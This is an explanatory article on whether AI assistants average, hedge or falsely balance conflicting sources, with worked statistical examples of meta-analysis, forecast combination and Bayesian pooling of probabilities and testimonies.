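# Do AI assistants split the difference when their sources disagree?

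## What does it mean to split the difference between sources?

To split the difference is to settle on a point between two positions, as when a buyer who offers $80 and a seller who asks $100 agree on $90. This works for prices because any price that both sides accept will do. That reason doesn't apply to facts, which don't depend on what anyone reports about them. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to reconcile conflicting studies, forecasts and testimonies. These assistants answer using a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Some users suspect them of a split-the-difference bias, which is a tendency to answer between disagreeing sources more often, or nearer the middle, than the evidence warrants.

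Suppose a user gives an assistant reports of two trials of the same drug and asks how much the drug helps. In the larger trial, with about 2,450 patients, 40% improved on a placebo and 50% on the drug, a benefit of 10 percentage points. In the smaller one, with 600 patients, 40% improved on the placebo and 60% on the drug, a benefit of 20 points. The assistant could answer in at least six ways.

| Answer | What would justify it |
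|---|---|
| "About 15 points" (the midpoint) | Both trials measure the same effect and are equally precise |
| "About 12 points" (a weighted mean) | Both measure the same effect, and the larger trial deserves four times the weight |
| "10 points" (one study's figure) | The smaller trial has a flaw serious enough to set it aside |
| "Somewhere from 10 to 20 points" (a range) | The effect varies, or the uncertainty matters to the user |
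| "The evidence is mixed" | The trials point towards different conclusions and nothing favours either |
| "The smaller trial enrolled only severe cases, and the drug helps them more" | The trial reports bear this out |

The midpoint is hard to defend for these two trials because it gives 600 patients the same weight as 2,450. Saying "the evidence is mixed" is also odd, because both trials found that the drug helps and differ only in how much. And if the explanation about severe cases is correct, 15 points doesn't describe the drug's benefit in either group of patients.

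### Three forms of the suspected bias

When sources give different numbers, an assistant could average them, giving a weighted mean. This becomes a bias when the weights do not fit the evidence. The result need not lie near the middle. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) describes a simulated workplace discussion in which the consensus on a company's customer retention was about 82% and one analyst reported 49%. The model estimated 52–55%, far closer to the analyst's figure than to the midpoint of 65.5%. Giving one source all the weight amounts to choosing, which means adopting that source's answer and setting the others aside.

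An assistant answering in words can split the difference by hedging, which means committing to neither side or qualifying its conclusion heavily. Hedging is sometimes what a question needs. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, leaving out exceptions, such as severe allergies, that some of the pages it had found listed. A hedge counts as bias only when the evidence supports a firmer conclusion than the answer gives.

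The remaining form is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The term comes from criticism of journalism. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) give the example of a writer who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but added that it was fine for others to go on questioning it. They trace false balance to reporters' habit of presenting both sides so that readers can judge for themselves. This suits opinions, but reporters also do it with facts that anyone can check. Accusations of bias make the problem worse, because journalists over-correct to prove their neutrality.

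False balance and hedging often appear together, but either can occur alone. An assistant might describe one body of research as much stronger than another and still decline to draw a conclusion, which is hedging without false balance. It might also present a strong case and a weak one as equals and then firmly endorse one of them, which is false balance without hedging.

### How an assistant comes to hold conflicting sources

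A language model draws on both what it learned in training, which is stored in its numerical parameters, and the text in its input, often called its context. The context includes the user's question, any documents the user has attached and, in many products, material from the web. In a typical search mode, software sends a query to a search engine, picks relevant passages from the pages it finds and adds them to the input before the model writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and they call the passages retrieved documents.

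*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes contradictions among passages in the input, contradictions between the input and what the model learned in training, and inconsistencies within that learned knowledge, which show up when different wordings of a question get different answers. In the drug request, the two documents conflict with each other, but what the model learned in training can also affect its answer. If its training text included a third trial of the drug, the model may lean towards that trial's result, and an answer of 15 points could come from memory without any averaging. To isolate averaging, an experimenter has to find out what the model answers without the documents, or invent sources on a subject the model can't have learned about.

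Such conflicts are common. Liu and colleagues cite a finding from 2025 that a quarter of general-knowledge questions brought up contradictory evidence, even when the questions themselves were unambiguous. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, looked at why search results disagree. They took 458 queries from collections likely to provoke conflicts, retrieved about nine results for each, and had trained annotators classify the disagreements. The annotators found some conflict in 297 cases:

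- In 115, the sources gave compatible answers to different versions of the question. Whether public transport is faster than driving, for instance, depends on the city.
- In another 115, opinions or research findings did clash.
- In 62, some of the sources were out of date.
- In 5, a source contained misinformation.

The queries were hand-picked, so these proportions do not describe web searches in general. Still, in 177 of the 297 cases, the right response was to separate the questions or prefer the newer source rather than compromise between the sources.

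### Conflicts over a quantity

When sources disagree about a number, a midpoint is always easy to compute, but it may not mean anything. One query that Cattan and colleagues used was about when Toyota "first came". The search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years, and the full articles showed that these were the dates of different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. The mean of those three years falls in 1941, which doesn't answer any version of the question.

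A large disagreement causes a different problem. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) consider two sources that put the casualties of a battle at 15,000 and 1,500, and argue that a model that averages the figures fails both sources. Neither source offers any evidence for the average, 8,250. It is also not the only possible midpoint, since the geometric mean is about 4,700. They recommend that the model report the discrepancy instead. This is sound, but a reader who needs a best estimate will still want to know which source had the better means of counting.

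Part of any gap between two estimates may be due to chance. An estimate's standard error is the typical size of the error caused by chance in sampling, and it is about 2 points for the larger drug trial and 4 points for the smaller. The larger trial gets more weight because its standard error is smaller. An analyst can also use the standard errors to judge whether the trials conflict. If both measured the same effect, chance would separate their estimates by 10 points or more only about one time in forty, so a careful analyst would look for a difference in patients, doses or methods before combining them.

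### Conflicts over a claim, and between witnesses

Other disagreements concern a claim that is either true or false. Suppose one witness says the light was red when a car entered a crossing, and another says it was green. Amber lies between the two, but neither witness reported it. The probability of the claim can still take a middle value. It is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Giving "the light was red" a probability of 0.5 means judging it as likely to be true as false.

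Three further notions make it possible to say what that probability ought to be. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so that a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds: 4 to 1 becomes about +1.39, 1 to 4 becomes −1.39, and even odds become 0. Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds:

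odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The posterior is the probability that the claim is true after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose a light is equally likely to be red or green, and a witness who identifies its colour correctly 80% of the time reports red. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior probability of red is 80%. If an equally reliable witness then reports green, his report divides the odds by 4 and returns them to even, so the middle answer, 50%, is exactly right. If the second witness is instead right 95% of the time, his report divides the odds by 19, and the posterior for red falls to about 17%, even though the two witnesses' reports are the same as before.

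All of this assumes that the witnesses formed their views separately. Source dependence is a link between sources, such as a common origin or method, that makes their errors correlated. If the second witness only repeats what a friend at the roadside told him, he and the friend count as one witness. Shared origins therefore change how much weight each report deserves. If two independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, both report red, they bring the odds of red to 16 to 1, or 94%. Either report alone, or an average of the two, would give only 80%.

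### Differences of value

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the question of whether climate change is occurring with the question of whether one favours carbon taxes. Evidence can settle the first, but the second also depends on what a person cares about, so a balanced account may be what the user wants. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI responses on 20 divisive policy issues. One type of response gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging the trade-offs. Approval of these responses differed between the opposing camps by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of responses that simply took the participant's side. Because the study measured approval, it supports balance as a way of serving people who disagree about values,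 but gives no reason to think that balanced answers to factual questions are more accurate.

Developers ask for this kind of balance. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls for balanced information on political questions and several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, while also requiring factual accuracy. Some evidence suggests that models in general treat divisive topics differently. In the experiments of *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models told to answer yes or no nearly always did. The share of balanced answers was zero in most conditions and never rose above 11%, and the exceptions tended to be on abortion and LGBT rights. Because the instruction was so strict, the result is weak evidence of how often the same models would hedge without it.

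Questions of fact and questions of value are easy to confuse. Cattan and colleagues place "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in the same category as "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" and recommend a neutral summary of the viewpoints for both. That seems reasonable for the question about human nature. It is reasonable for paracetamol only if the trials on each side are similarly strong. If the better trials mostly agree, a neutral summary is false balance, because disagreement among sources does not establish that the evidence is even. Many everyday questions also involve both fact and value. Whether to take the drug from the opening example depends on the size of its benefit, a matter of fact, and on how much discomfort the patient will accept in return.

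### When a middle answer is a mistake

Assistants are suspected of an error that logic textbooks call the argument to moderation, or *argumentum ad temperantiam*. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) defines it, in a catalogue of fallacies, as the assertion that between any two positions there is a compromise that must be correct. It is an informal fallacy because the fault is in the assumption that the compromise must be correct, not in the argument's logical form. Compromises are often correct, as with the two equally reliable witnesses, but this is because of the evidence and not because they lie between two positions.

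For the same reason, a single middle answer can't show that an assistant is biased. An answer of 15 points is right for two equally precise trials of the same effect but wrong for the two trials described above. To detect a bias, an experimenter needs cases where the evidence at least roughly determines the correct answer, and enough of them to see whether the errors lean towards the middle. Some of those cases should have a correct answer close to one source or outside the range of both, because a model that always averaged would score perfectly on a test of evenly matched sources.

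Models may also make the opposite error, taking one source's side instead of splitting the difference. Creanga and colleagues gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about a night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. When they asked only for a summary, the model often adopted one side's version. The test covered a single episode, and another language model judged the results.

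## When is the average of conflicting estimates the right answer?

For the two drug trials in the previous section, the weighted mean of 12 points gave the larger trial four times the weight of the smaller. The calculation behind those weights assumes that both sources measure the same quantity, that neither is systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, meaning that knowing one would not help predict the other. Whether averaging is right depends largely on which of these assumptions hold.

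### Weighting by precision

Let one source report x₁ with standard error s₁, and another report x₂ with standard error s₂. A combined estimate gives a share w of the weight to x₁ and the rest to x₂:

combined estimate = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. With independent errors, the variance of the combined estimate is

w²·s₁² + (1 − w)²·s₂²

and the best w makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives w·s₁² = (1 − w)·s₂², and so

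w = (1/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Inverse-variance weighting gives each source a weight proportional to one over its variance, and it works for any number of sources. In economics it goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who looked for the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). In medicine it is a standard method of meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, the Cochrane network's manual for reviewers of medical evidence.

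Suppose a precise source reports 10 with a standard error of 1, and a rough source reports 20 with a standard error of 3. Their weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/9, so the precise source gets 90% of the total:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.0

This estimate has a standard error of 0.95, slightly smaller than that of the precise source alone. The midpoint, 15, has a standard error of 1.6, so taking it is worse, on average, than ignoring the rough source. In general, the midpoint of two estimates is better than the more precise one only if the other's standard error is less than about 1.7 times as large.

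Equal weights do little harm when the sources are similarly precise. With standard errors of 1 and 1.2, the midpoint's variance is only 3% above the lowest achievable. With standard errors of 1 and 3, it is nearly three times the lowest achievable.

### When the gap is too large for chance

Inverse-variance weights depend only on the standard errors. The precise source would still get 90% of the weight if the rough one had reported 1,000, so the calculation can't show that something is wrong.

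A separate check can test whether the two reports are consistent with a single true value. If they are both measuring one value, the difference between them has a standard error of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. The actual difference is 10, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 640 cases. More plausibly, the sources measured somewhat different things, or at least one is less accurate than it looks.

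A random-effects analysis takes up the idea that they measured different things. It assumes that the true value varies from one study to the next, as a drug's benefit might vary between hospitals, and that it does so with some variance τ² (tau squared). The earlier calculation, which assumes one true value, is a fixed-effect analysis. The simplest way to estimate τ² is the method that DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986. For two sources it amounts to asking how much variation would make the observed gap typical. The expected squared gap is the sum of the two sampling variances plus twice τ², so

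10² = 1 + 9 + 2τ², which gives τ² = 45

Statisticians have since developed better estimators for larger collections of studies, but with only two estimates the current default in Cochrane's software also gives τ² = 45. The analyst then adds τ² to each source's own variance before computing the weights, a formula Cochrane (2022) teaches in its training slides. This raises the variances from 1 and 9 to 46 and 54. The more precise source gets 54% of the weight, and the answer is 0.54 × 10 + 0.46 × 20 = 14.6.

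We could instead assume that there is one true value and that both sources understated their errors by the same factor. The weights then stay the same, and only the uncertainty grows. We could also assume that the rough source made a mistake and deserves no weight. The table gives the estimate under each assumption with a 95% interval, a range constructed to contain the true value 95% of the time if the assumption holds.

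| Assumption about the gap | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One true value, and the gap is a fluke | 11.0 | 9.1 to 12.9 |
| One true value, and both standard errors are too small by the same factor | 11.0 | 5.1 to 16.9 |
| The true value varies between studies | 14.6 | 4.8 to 24.4 |
| The rough source is wrong | 10.0 | 8.0 to 12.0 |

The two reports alone can't settle which row is right. That takes knowledge of how the sources got their numbers.

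A competent statistician could defend an answer of 14.6, even though it looks very much like splitting the difference. A large unexplained gap always pulls a random-effects estimate towards the midpoint, because τ² is so large that the difference in precision barely affects the weights. But 14.6, unlike 11.0, estimates the average over a population of settings from which these two come. Few people who ask how much a drug will help them want the average over all hospitals. For a reader whose situation matches the precise source's, the same random-effects model gives 10.1, and for one whose situation matches the rough source's, it gives 19.1.

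Two studies also give very little information about how much studies vary. The interval from 4.8 to 24.4 is calculated as if τ² were known to be 45. Deeks and colleagues describe an alternative that allows for the uncertainty in τ², and with two studies it multiplies the standard error by 12.71 instead of the usual 1.96. Here that gives an interval from about −49 to 78, which is too wide to be useful. They think the usual interval is probably too narrow in such cases and the alternative often far too wide, and they advise reviewers to compare the two.

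### What the Cochrane Handbook advises

Study results sometimes vary more than chance would produce, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Deeks and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether pooling the results makes sense before computing anything. The Handbook allows pooling only when participants, treatments and outcomes are similar enough for the result to be clinically meaningful. How similar they need to be depends on the question. Combining apples and oranges is pointless if the question is about apples, but may be reasonable if it is about fruit.

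If the results still differ too much, reviewers are advised to check the data first. A reviewer who enters standard errors where the software expects standard deviations will create severe heterogeneity where there was none. Changing the scale used to measure the effect may also remove the conflict. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it prevents more cases where the risk is higher, so trials that agree on the relative benefit will disagree on the absolute one.

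Reviewers can also decline to pool. Deeks and colleagues consider this especially where results vary widely or point in opposite directions, because an average could then mislead. Fixed-effect pooling in particular can produce an effect that "does not actually exist in any population". They are also wary of excluding the study that disagrees, because almost any study differs from the others in some respect, and a reviewer who wants an excuse to exclude one will find it.

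Deeks and colleagues don't treat random-effects pooling as a cure either. It describes the variation without explaining it, and it shifts weight towards small studies. In the example, the rough source's share of the weight rose from 10% to 46%. If small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, this shift makes the bias worse. Deeks and colleagues also say that the choice between the two models should depend on whether it is plausible, given what the studies did, that they all measured the same thing, and not on a statistical test for heterogeneity.

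### The case for the plain average

Opinions and forecasts often come without standard errors, which inverse-variance weighting requires. The argument for averaging them anyway relies on two estimates falling on opposite sides of the truth, which *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls bracketing.

The estimates of 10 and 20 might instead come from two people of unknown skill. If the truth is 14, their errors are 4 and 6, or 5 on average, but the midpoint is off by only 1 because one person's underestimate cancels most of the other's overestimate. If the truth is 8, both people are too high. Their errors are 2 and 12, or 7 on average, and the midpoint is also off by 7. The midpoint's error is never larger than the two people's average error, and it is smaller whenever the truth lies between their estimates. Larrick and Soll found that many people miss this and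 expect an average to be only as accurate as the individual estimates are on average.

However, the comparison with the average person shows only that the midpoint beats picking one of the two estimates at random. To beat both, the midpoint has to be closer to the truth than either estimate is, which here requires a truth between 12.5 and 17.5. If the truth is 11, the two estimates still bracket it, but the midpoint is four times as far off as the better estimate. Averaging is therefore most attractive when nobody can tell who the better judge is, and *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* describes how hard it is to identify experts reliably. The same review points out that independent errors are more likely to bracket the truth. Two people with the same training and information tend to err in the same direction.

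Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and found almost unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy. Simple averages often did about as well as more complicated methods. One study in the review found that the first two or three forecasts brought most of the improvement, though another recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters.

More recent results mostly agree. Wang and colleagues describe a forecasting competition on 100,000 data series, reported in 2020, in which an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series and the median of four simple methods came sixth overall. The overall runner-up, however, used weights learned from 42 features of the series across the whole collection. Estimated weights can improve a forecast when there is a lot of data to learn them from.

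### Why estimated weights often fail to win

In theory, the best weights for combining forecasts can't do worse than equal weights. But a forecaster has to estimate the best weights from past errors, and those estimates are uncertain. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that this uncertainty is enough to explain why plain averages are repeatedly more accurate than weighted ones.

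That explanation works only if the possible gain from better weights is small. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compared this gain with the error added by estimating the weights. With m forecasts and T past occasions to learn from, estimating the weights raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, which is 6% for seven forecasters and 100 occasions. They then generated many random sets of equally accurate forecasters whose errors were positively correlated. For seven forecasters, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the added error with 100 occasions, and about 90% were still smaller with 200.

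They based those conditions on a long-running survey of professional forecasters in the United States. From its predictions of economic growth between 1968 and 2019 they formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had overlapped for more than 40 periods. On data not used to fit the weights, the plain average won in about half the groups. This is closer to a tie than to a victory for averaging, but a tie favours the method that needs no data. Weights paid off most in theory when several forecasters were near-duplicates of one another, and the best course then was to drop some forecasts and average the rest. (Sources that share an origin are the subject of a later section.)

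*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead attributes the pattern to the way forecasters build and test combinations. They usually fit the individual forecasting models first and the weights afterwards, and the variability of the models can hide even large differences caused by the weights. If so, some of the ties reflect weak tests. The question is still open, and *The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes training a neural network to estimate the weights, using simulated series for which the true weights are known.

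An assistant reading two reports usually has no track record for either, so equal weights seem reasonable, but only if it has no other information about their precision. In the example of 10 and 20, the reports included standard errors, so nobody had to estimate precision from past performance, and the forecasting results give no reason to answer 15. Those results do support a midpoint between two forecasts from comparable institutions that differ by an ordinary amount.

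### When one source is simply wrong

All the methods so far treat each source as a noisy estimate of the truth. Some errors don't fit that description, such as when a clerk copies a number from the wrong column or a translator mistakes thousands for millions. It makes little sense to give a small weight to a figure that may contain such an error, because the figure should get full weight if it is sound and none if it isn't.

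Suppose one source reports 100 and is sound with probability 0.9, and another reports 200 and is sound with probability 0.6. Sound sources have errors with a standard deviation of 2. An unsound source may give any number from 0 to 300, regardless of the truth. Before the reports, the truth was equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. Each source may be sound or unsound, independently of the other, which gives four cases.

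| Case | Probability beforehand | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both are sound | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | almost 0 |
| Only the source reporting 100 is sound | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 78% |
| Only the source reporting 200 is sound | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 13% |
| Neither is sound | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 9% |

Before the reports, the most likely case was that both sources were sound, but two sound sources would almost never differ by 100. The reports are equally probable in each of the other three cases, so the relative probabilities of those cases don't change. The odds favor 100 over 200 by 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1. The posterior distribution over all possible values has a tall peak at 100 and a smaller one at 200. The probability that the true value lies between 110 and 190 is about 2%.

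Averaging gives badly wrong answers here. Inverse-variance weighting assumes both sources are sound and equally precise, so it gives 150, with a standard error of only 1.4. Random-effects pooling also gives 150. It normally assumes that true values follow a bell curve, which has a single peak, and Deeks and colleagues note that such assumptions are hard to verify. Weighting by the reliabilities, 0.9 and 0.6, gives 140, which is no better. A reliability is the probability that a source is sound, so using it as a share of an average changes its meaning. Clemen records a related debate from around 1980 about whether forecasters should weight a forecast by its chance of outperforming the others or by the chance that its model is the true one.

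The same assumptions favour averaging when the sources nearly agree. If they had reported 100 and 104, the probability that both were sound would be about 95%, and the natural answer would be 102. With these numbers, both sources are more likely than not to be sound if the gap is below about 8, so the midpoint is sensible. When the gap is well above 8, at least one source is almost certainly wrong. A sensible assistant might therefore average the estimates when the gap is small and choose between them when it is large, without being inconsistent.

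### The best number depends on the cost of error

Even with the posterior fully worked out, someone who has to give a single number needs to know how errors will count. If the penalty is the square of the error, the expected penalty for an answer is

posterior variance + (answer − posterior mean)²

The expected squared error is smallest when the answer equals the posterior mean. In the example, the mean is about 117, counting the 9% chance that neither source is sound. If only answers close to the truth get credit, the best answer is the taller peak, 100. If the penalty is proportional to the error, the best answer is the median, which the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The median is also very close to 100.

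| Answer | Root of the expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 22 | 78% |
| 117 | 43 | 31 | 0.3% |
| 150 | 54 | 52 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 93 | 86 | 13% |

Under squared error, 117 is the best answer by a small margin, although it is almost certainly not close to the truth. Squaring penalizes large errors heavily, and answering 117 reduces the error if the truth turns out to be 200. The midpoint is not the best answer under any of the three measures.

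Errors in one direction may also do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose the number is how many doses of an antidote a town will need, and each missing dose does nine times as much harm as a spare one. The best order is then the number of doses that the true need has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Here that is almost exactly 200, the figure from the less reliable source. This doesn't make 200 the most credible estimate of the need, so an assistant that recommends ordering 200 doses should present that number as an order size, not as its estimate. Wang and colleagues similarly report that the optimal weights for combining forecasts can change considerably when overestimates and underestimates are not equally harmful.

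People who ask an assistant how large something is rarely say how much errors of different sizes matter to them. Most would probably be surprised to learn that an answer of 117 had almost no chance of being close, so the most likely value is a better default than the mean when the assistant gives only one number.

### When to give more than one number

An assistant can often report a range along with the average. A range describes the posterior distribution well if it has a single broad peak. When studies vary, Deeks and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which covers the values likely in a new, similar setting, but only if there are roughly five or more studies. With two studies, an assistant can report that the estimates run from 10 to 20, but it has little basis for claiming that the next study will fall in that range.

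If the posterior has two peaks, a range from 100 to 200 misleadingly suggests that 150 is a likely value. It is more accurate to say that the figure is probably about 100, with roughly a one-in-eight chance that it is about 200. This also shows the user what to check. Unlike averaging, finding out whether the source reporting 100 made a mistake would resolve most of the uncertainty.

Explaining the conflict is better still, if the explanation is true. For example, the smaller drug trial may have enrolled only severe cases. But explanations are easy to invent after the fact. Deeks and colleagues doubt the value of searching for causes across very few studies, and cite advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic examined. They put more trust in differences found within a single study. Here, that means checking whether severe patients in the larger trial benefited more than its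 other patients. If they did not, the explanation loses most of its support, and the pooled estimate would again be 12 points if the true benefit is the same in both trials, or 14.4 if it varies for unknown reasons.

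## How should conflicting probabilities and testimonies be combined?

Each source's probability for a claim sums up the evidence that source has seen, whereas two measurements of a length are attempts to read the same number. The best combined probability therefore depends on how much of their evidence the sources share, and it can lie outside the range of their answers.

### Three rules and one example

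Suppose two geologists both start with a probability of 0.5 that a well will strike water. Each then runs a separate test, and the tests' errors are independent. The first geologist now gives a probability of 0.9, and the second gives 0.4.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂

The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, L₁ and L₂, and turns the result back into a probability:

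L = w·L₁ + (1 − w)·L₂

Bayes' rule leads to a third method. Both geologists started from the same prior log-odds, L₀, and each added the evidence from one test. The sum L₁ + L₂ therefore counts each test once but the starting point twice, so L₀ has to be subtracted:

L = L₁ + L₂ − L₀

In terms of odds, this means multiplying the two sources' odds and dividing by the prior odds.

| Rule | Calculation with equal weights | Probability of water |
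|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2 | 0.65 |
| Logarithmic pool | odds of √(9 × 2/3) = 2.45 | 0.71 |
| Bayesian combination | odds of 9 × 2/3 ÷ 1 = 6 | 0.86 |

Since the tests are independent, 0.86 is correct. The first test result was nine times as likely with water present as without it. The second was only one and a half times as likely without water as with it, so it lowers the first geologist's confidence slightly. Both pools move the estimate much further towards 0.4.

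The prior matters even more when a claim starts out improbable. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of having a disease, and two doctors, using separate tests, each arrive at 0.4. Either pool gives 0.4. However, each test raised the odds from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 36, to 4, so the right answer is 0.8.

If one source says 0.8 and the other says 0.2, both pools give 0.5 when the sources are weighted equally. Whether 0.5 is right also depends on the prior.

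| Shared prior | Correct combination of 0.8 and 0.2 | What the sources found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Equally strong evidence on opposite sides |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | The second source found nothing either way |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Both found evidence for the claim |

With more than two sources, the method adds all their log-odds and subtracts L₀ once for each source after the first. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where they expect sun four days in five. If all of them put the chance of sun on Saturday at 0.8, the combined probability stays at 0.8. If they had started from 0.5, the same reports would be strong evidence of sun.

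### What each rule preserves

Instead of working through examples, one can list the conditions that a good rule should meet and see which rules meet them. Genest and Zidek reviewed this work in 1986, and Dietrich and List give a more recent account in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). One natural condition, called unanimity, is that if all the sources hold the same opinions, the combination should match them. Another is that the combined probability of a claim should depend only on the sources' probabilities for that claim. When there are more than two possibilities, only linear pools satisfy both conditions.

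Linear pools fail in other ways. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person thinks each of two coins has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, another thinks 2/3, and both regard the tosses as independent. Suppose the first coin lands heads. If the two people update on this and then average their probabilities, the second coin's chance of heads is 1/2. If they average first and then update, it is 5/9, because the averaged probabilities no longer treat the tosses as independent. The logarithmic pool gives 1/2 in either order.

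The answer of 5/9 makes sense, though, if one of the two people is right about both coins and nobody knows which. A first toss of heads then makes it more likely that the person who expected heads is right, and 5/9 follows from Bayes' rule. The linear pool suits cases like this, where one source has the right probability, the other is worthless, and nothing in the reports shows which is which. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as a way to reach the truth. The second claim seems slightly too strong, although such cases are probably rare.

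Their case for the other two rules depends on what the sources know. They favour the logarithmic pool when the sources all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If all the sources learn a new fact, the pool counts it once, because the weights add up to one. They favour multiplication when each source has private information on top of a shared background. Multiplication counts each private item in full, but it would also count a fact that everyone has learned once per source, unless the calculation treats that fact as part of the shared prior.

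Multiplication also violates unanimity, and Dietrich and List argue that it should. If every member of a climate panel reaches 0.9 from a much lower prior, using different evidence, the panel has more evidence than any one member, so its combined probability should be above 0.9. If they all read the same report, the combined probability should stay at 0.9.

Real sources usually share some of their information. The fully Bayesian solution is to treat the reports themselves as evidence and work out how probable that set of reports would be if the claim were true and if it were false. This works in principle for any kind of dependence between sources, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. Easwaran and colleagues calculate that someone consulting two people about two claims, with all probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, would have to consider over 300,000 combinations. Simple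 rules such as logarithmic pooling avoid this calculation, but Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, find that logarithmic pooling matches the full solution only under restrictive conditions.

### Why averages often need pushing outwards

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one. In an example adapted from *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026), patients come in three equally common types. The first doctor can't tell type A from type B, the second can't tell B from C, and each reports the correct average probability for the patients they can't tell apart.

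| Patient type | First doctor | Second doctor | Average | True probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

About 43% of all patients have the disease. For every type, the average is closer to that base rate than the true probability is. The best answer is the second doctor's figure for type A and the first doctor's for type C, and it lies between the two figures only for type B. Finding these answers requires knowing which patients each doctor confuses. Tang and Zhang show that a computer can efficiently build a calibrated combination from this knowledge if the combination's answers can be partly random. If the same patient must always get the same answer, the problem is computationally intractable in general.

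Forecasters often correct for this timidity by extremizing, which means moving the average away from 0.5. One method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. The factor should depend on how independent the sources are. If n sources are independent and the prior is even, Bayes' rule adds their log-odds, so the right factor is n. If all the sources have the same information, the right factor is 1. Partly dependent sources fall in between. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that someone might judge five such people to be worth three independent ones and give each a weight of 3/5, which makes the factor 3. If all five say 0.7, the combined probability is 0.7 with a factor of 1, 0.93 with a factor of 3 and 0.99 with a factor of 5.

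Random error is a second reason for extremizing. Someone whose evidence supports 0.95 can report a figure that is much too low but not one that is much too high, so errors near the ends of the scale pull the average toward the middle.

Extremizing overshoots when the sources share more evidence than the factor allows for, or when they are already overconfident. It can also move a forecast in the wrong direction, because it pushes away from 0.5 rather than away from the prior. For the two doctors who both started from a prior of 0.1 and said 0.4, a factor of 2 lowers the forecast to 0.31, while the right answer is 0.8.

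### When nobody knows how the sources are related

Most Bayesian work on combining forecasts, including a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, assumes a particular family of relationships between the sources. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, point out that such methods may perform badly if the assumption is wrong. They look for a rule that performs reasonably well whatever the relationship between the sources. Their rule uses only two experts' probabilities, without information about the prior or how the experts reached them.

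A rule's score is its regret, which is how much its expected squared error exceeds that of an ideal forecaster who sees all the experts' evidence and knows how it arose. When the experts' evidence is independent given the underlying situation, a rule that combines their log-odds has a worst-case regret of about 0.0255, and no rule can do better than about 0.0234. The square root of 0.0255 is about 0.16, so in the worst case the rule's forecast is typically about 16 percentage points from the ideal one.

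If the sources may be related in any way, the lowest achievable worst-case regret rises to 0.25, and always answering 0.5 achieves it. Suppose two people each look at one of two hidden coins, and the claim is that the coins match. Each person gives a probability of 0.5, and someone who hears only those probabilities can't improve on 0.5, even though the two people together know the answer.

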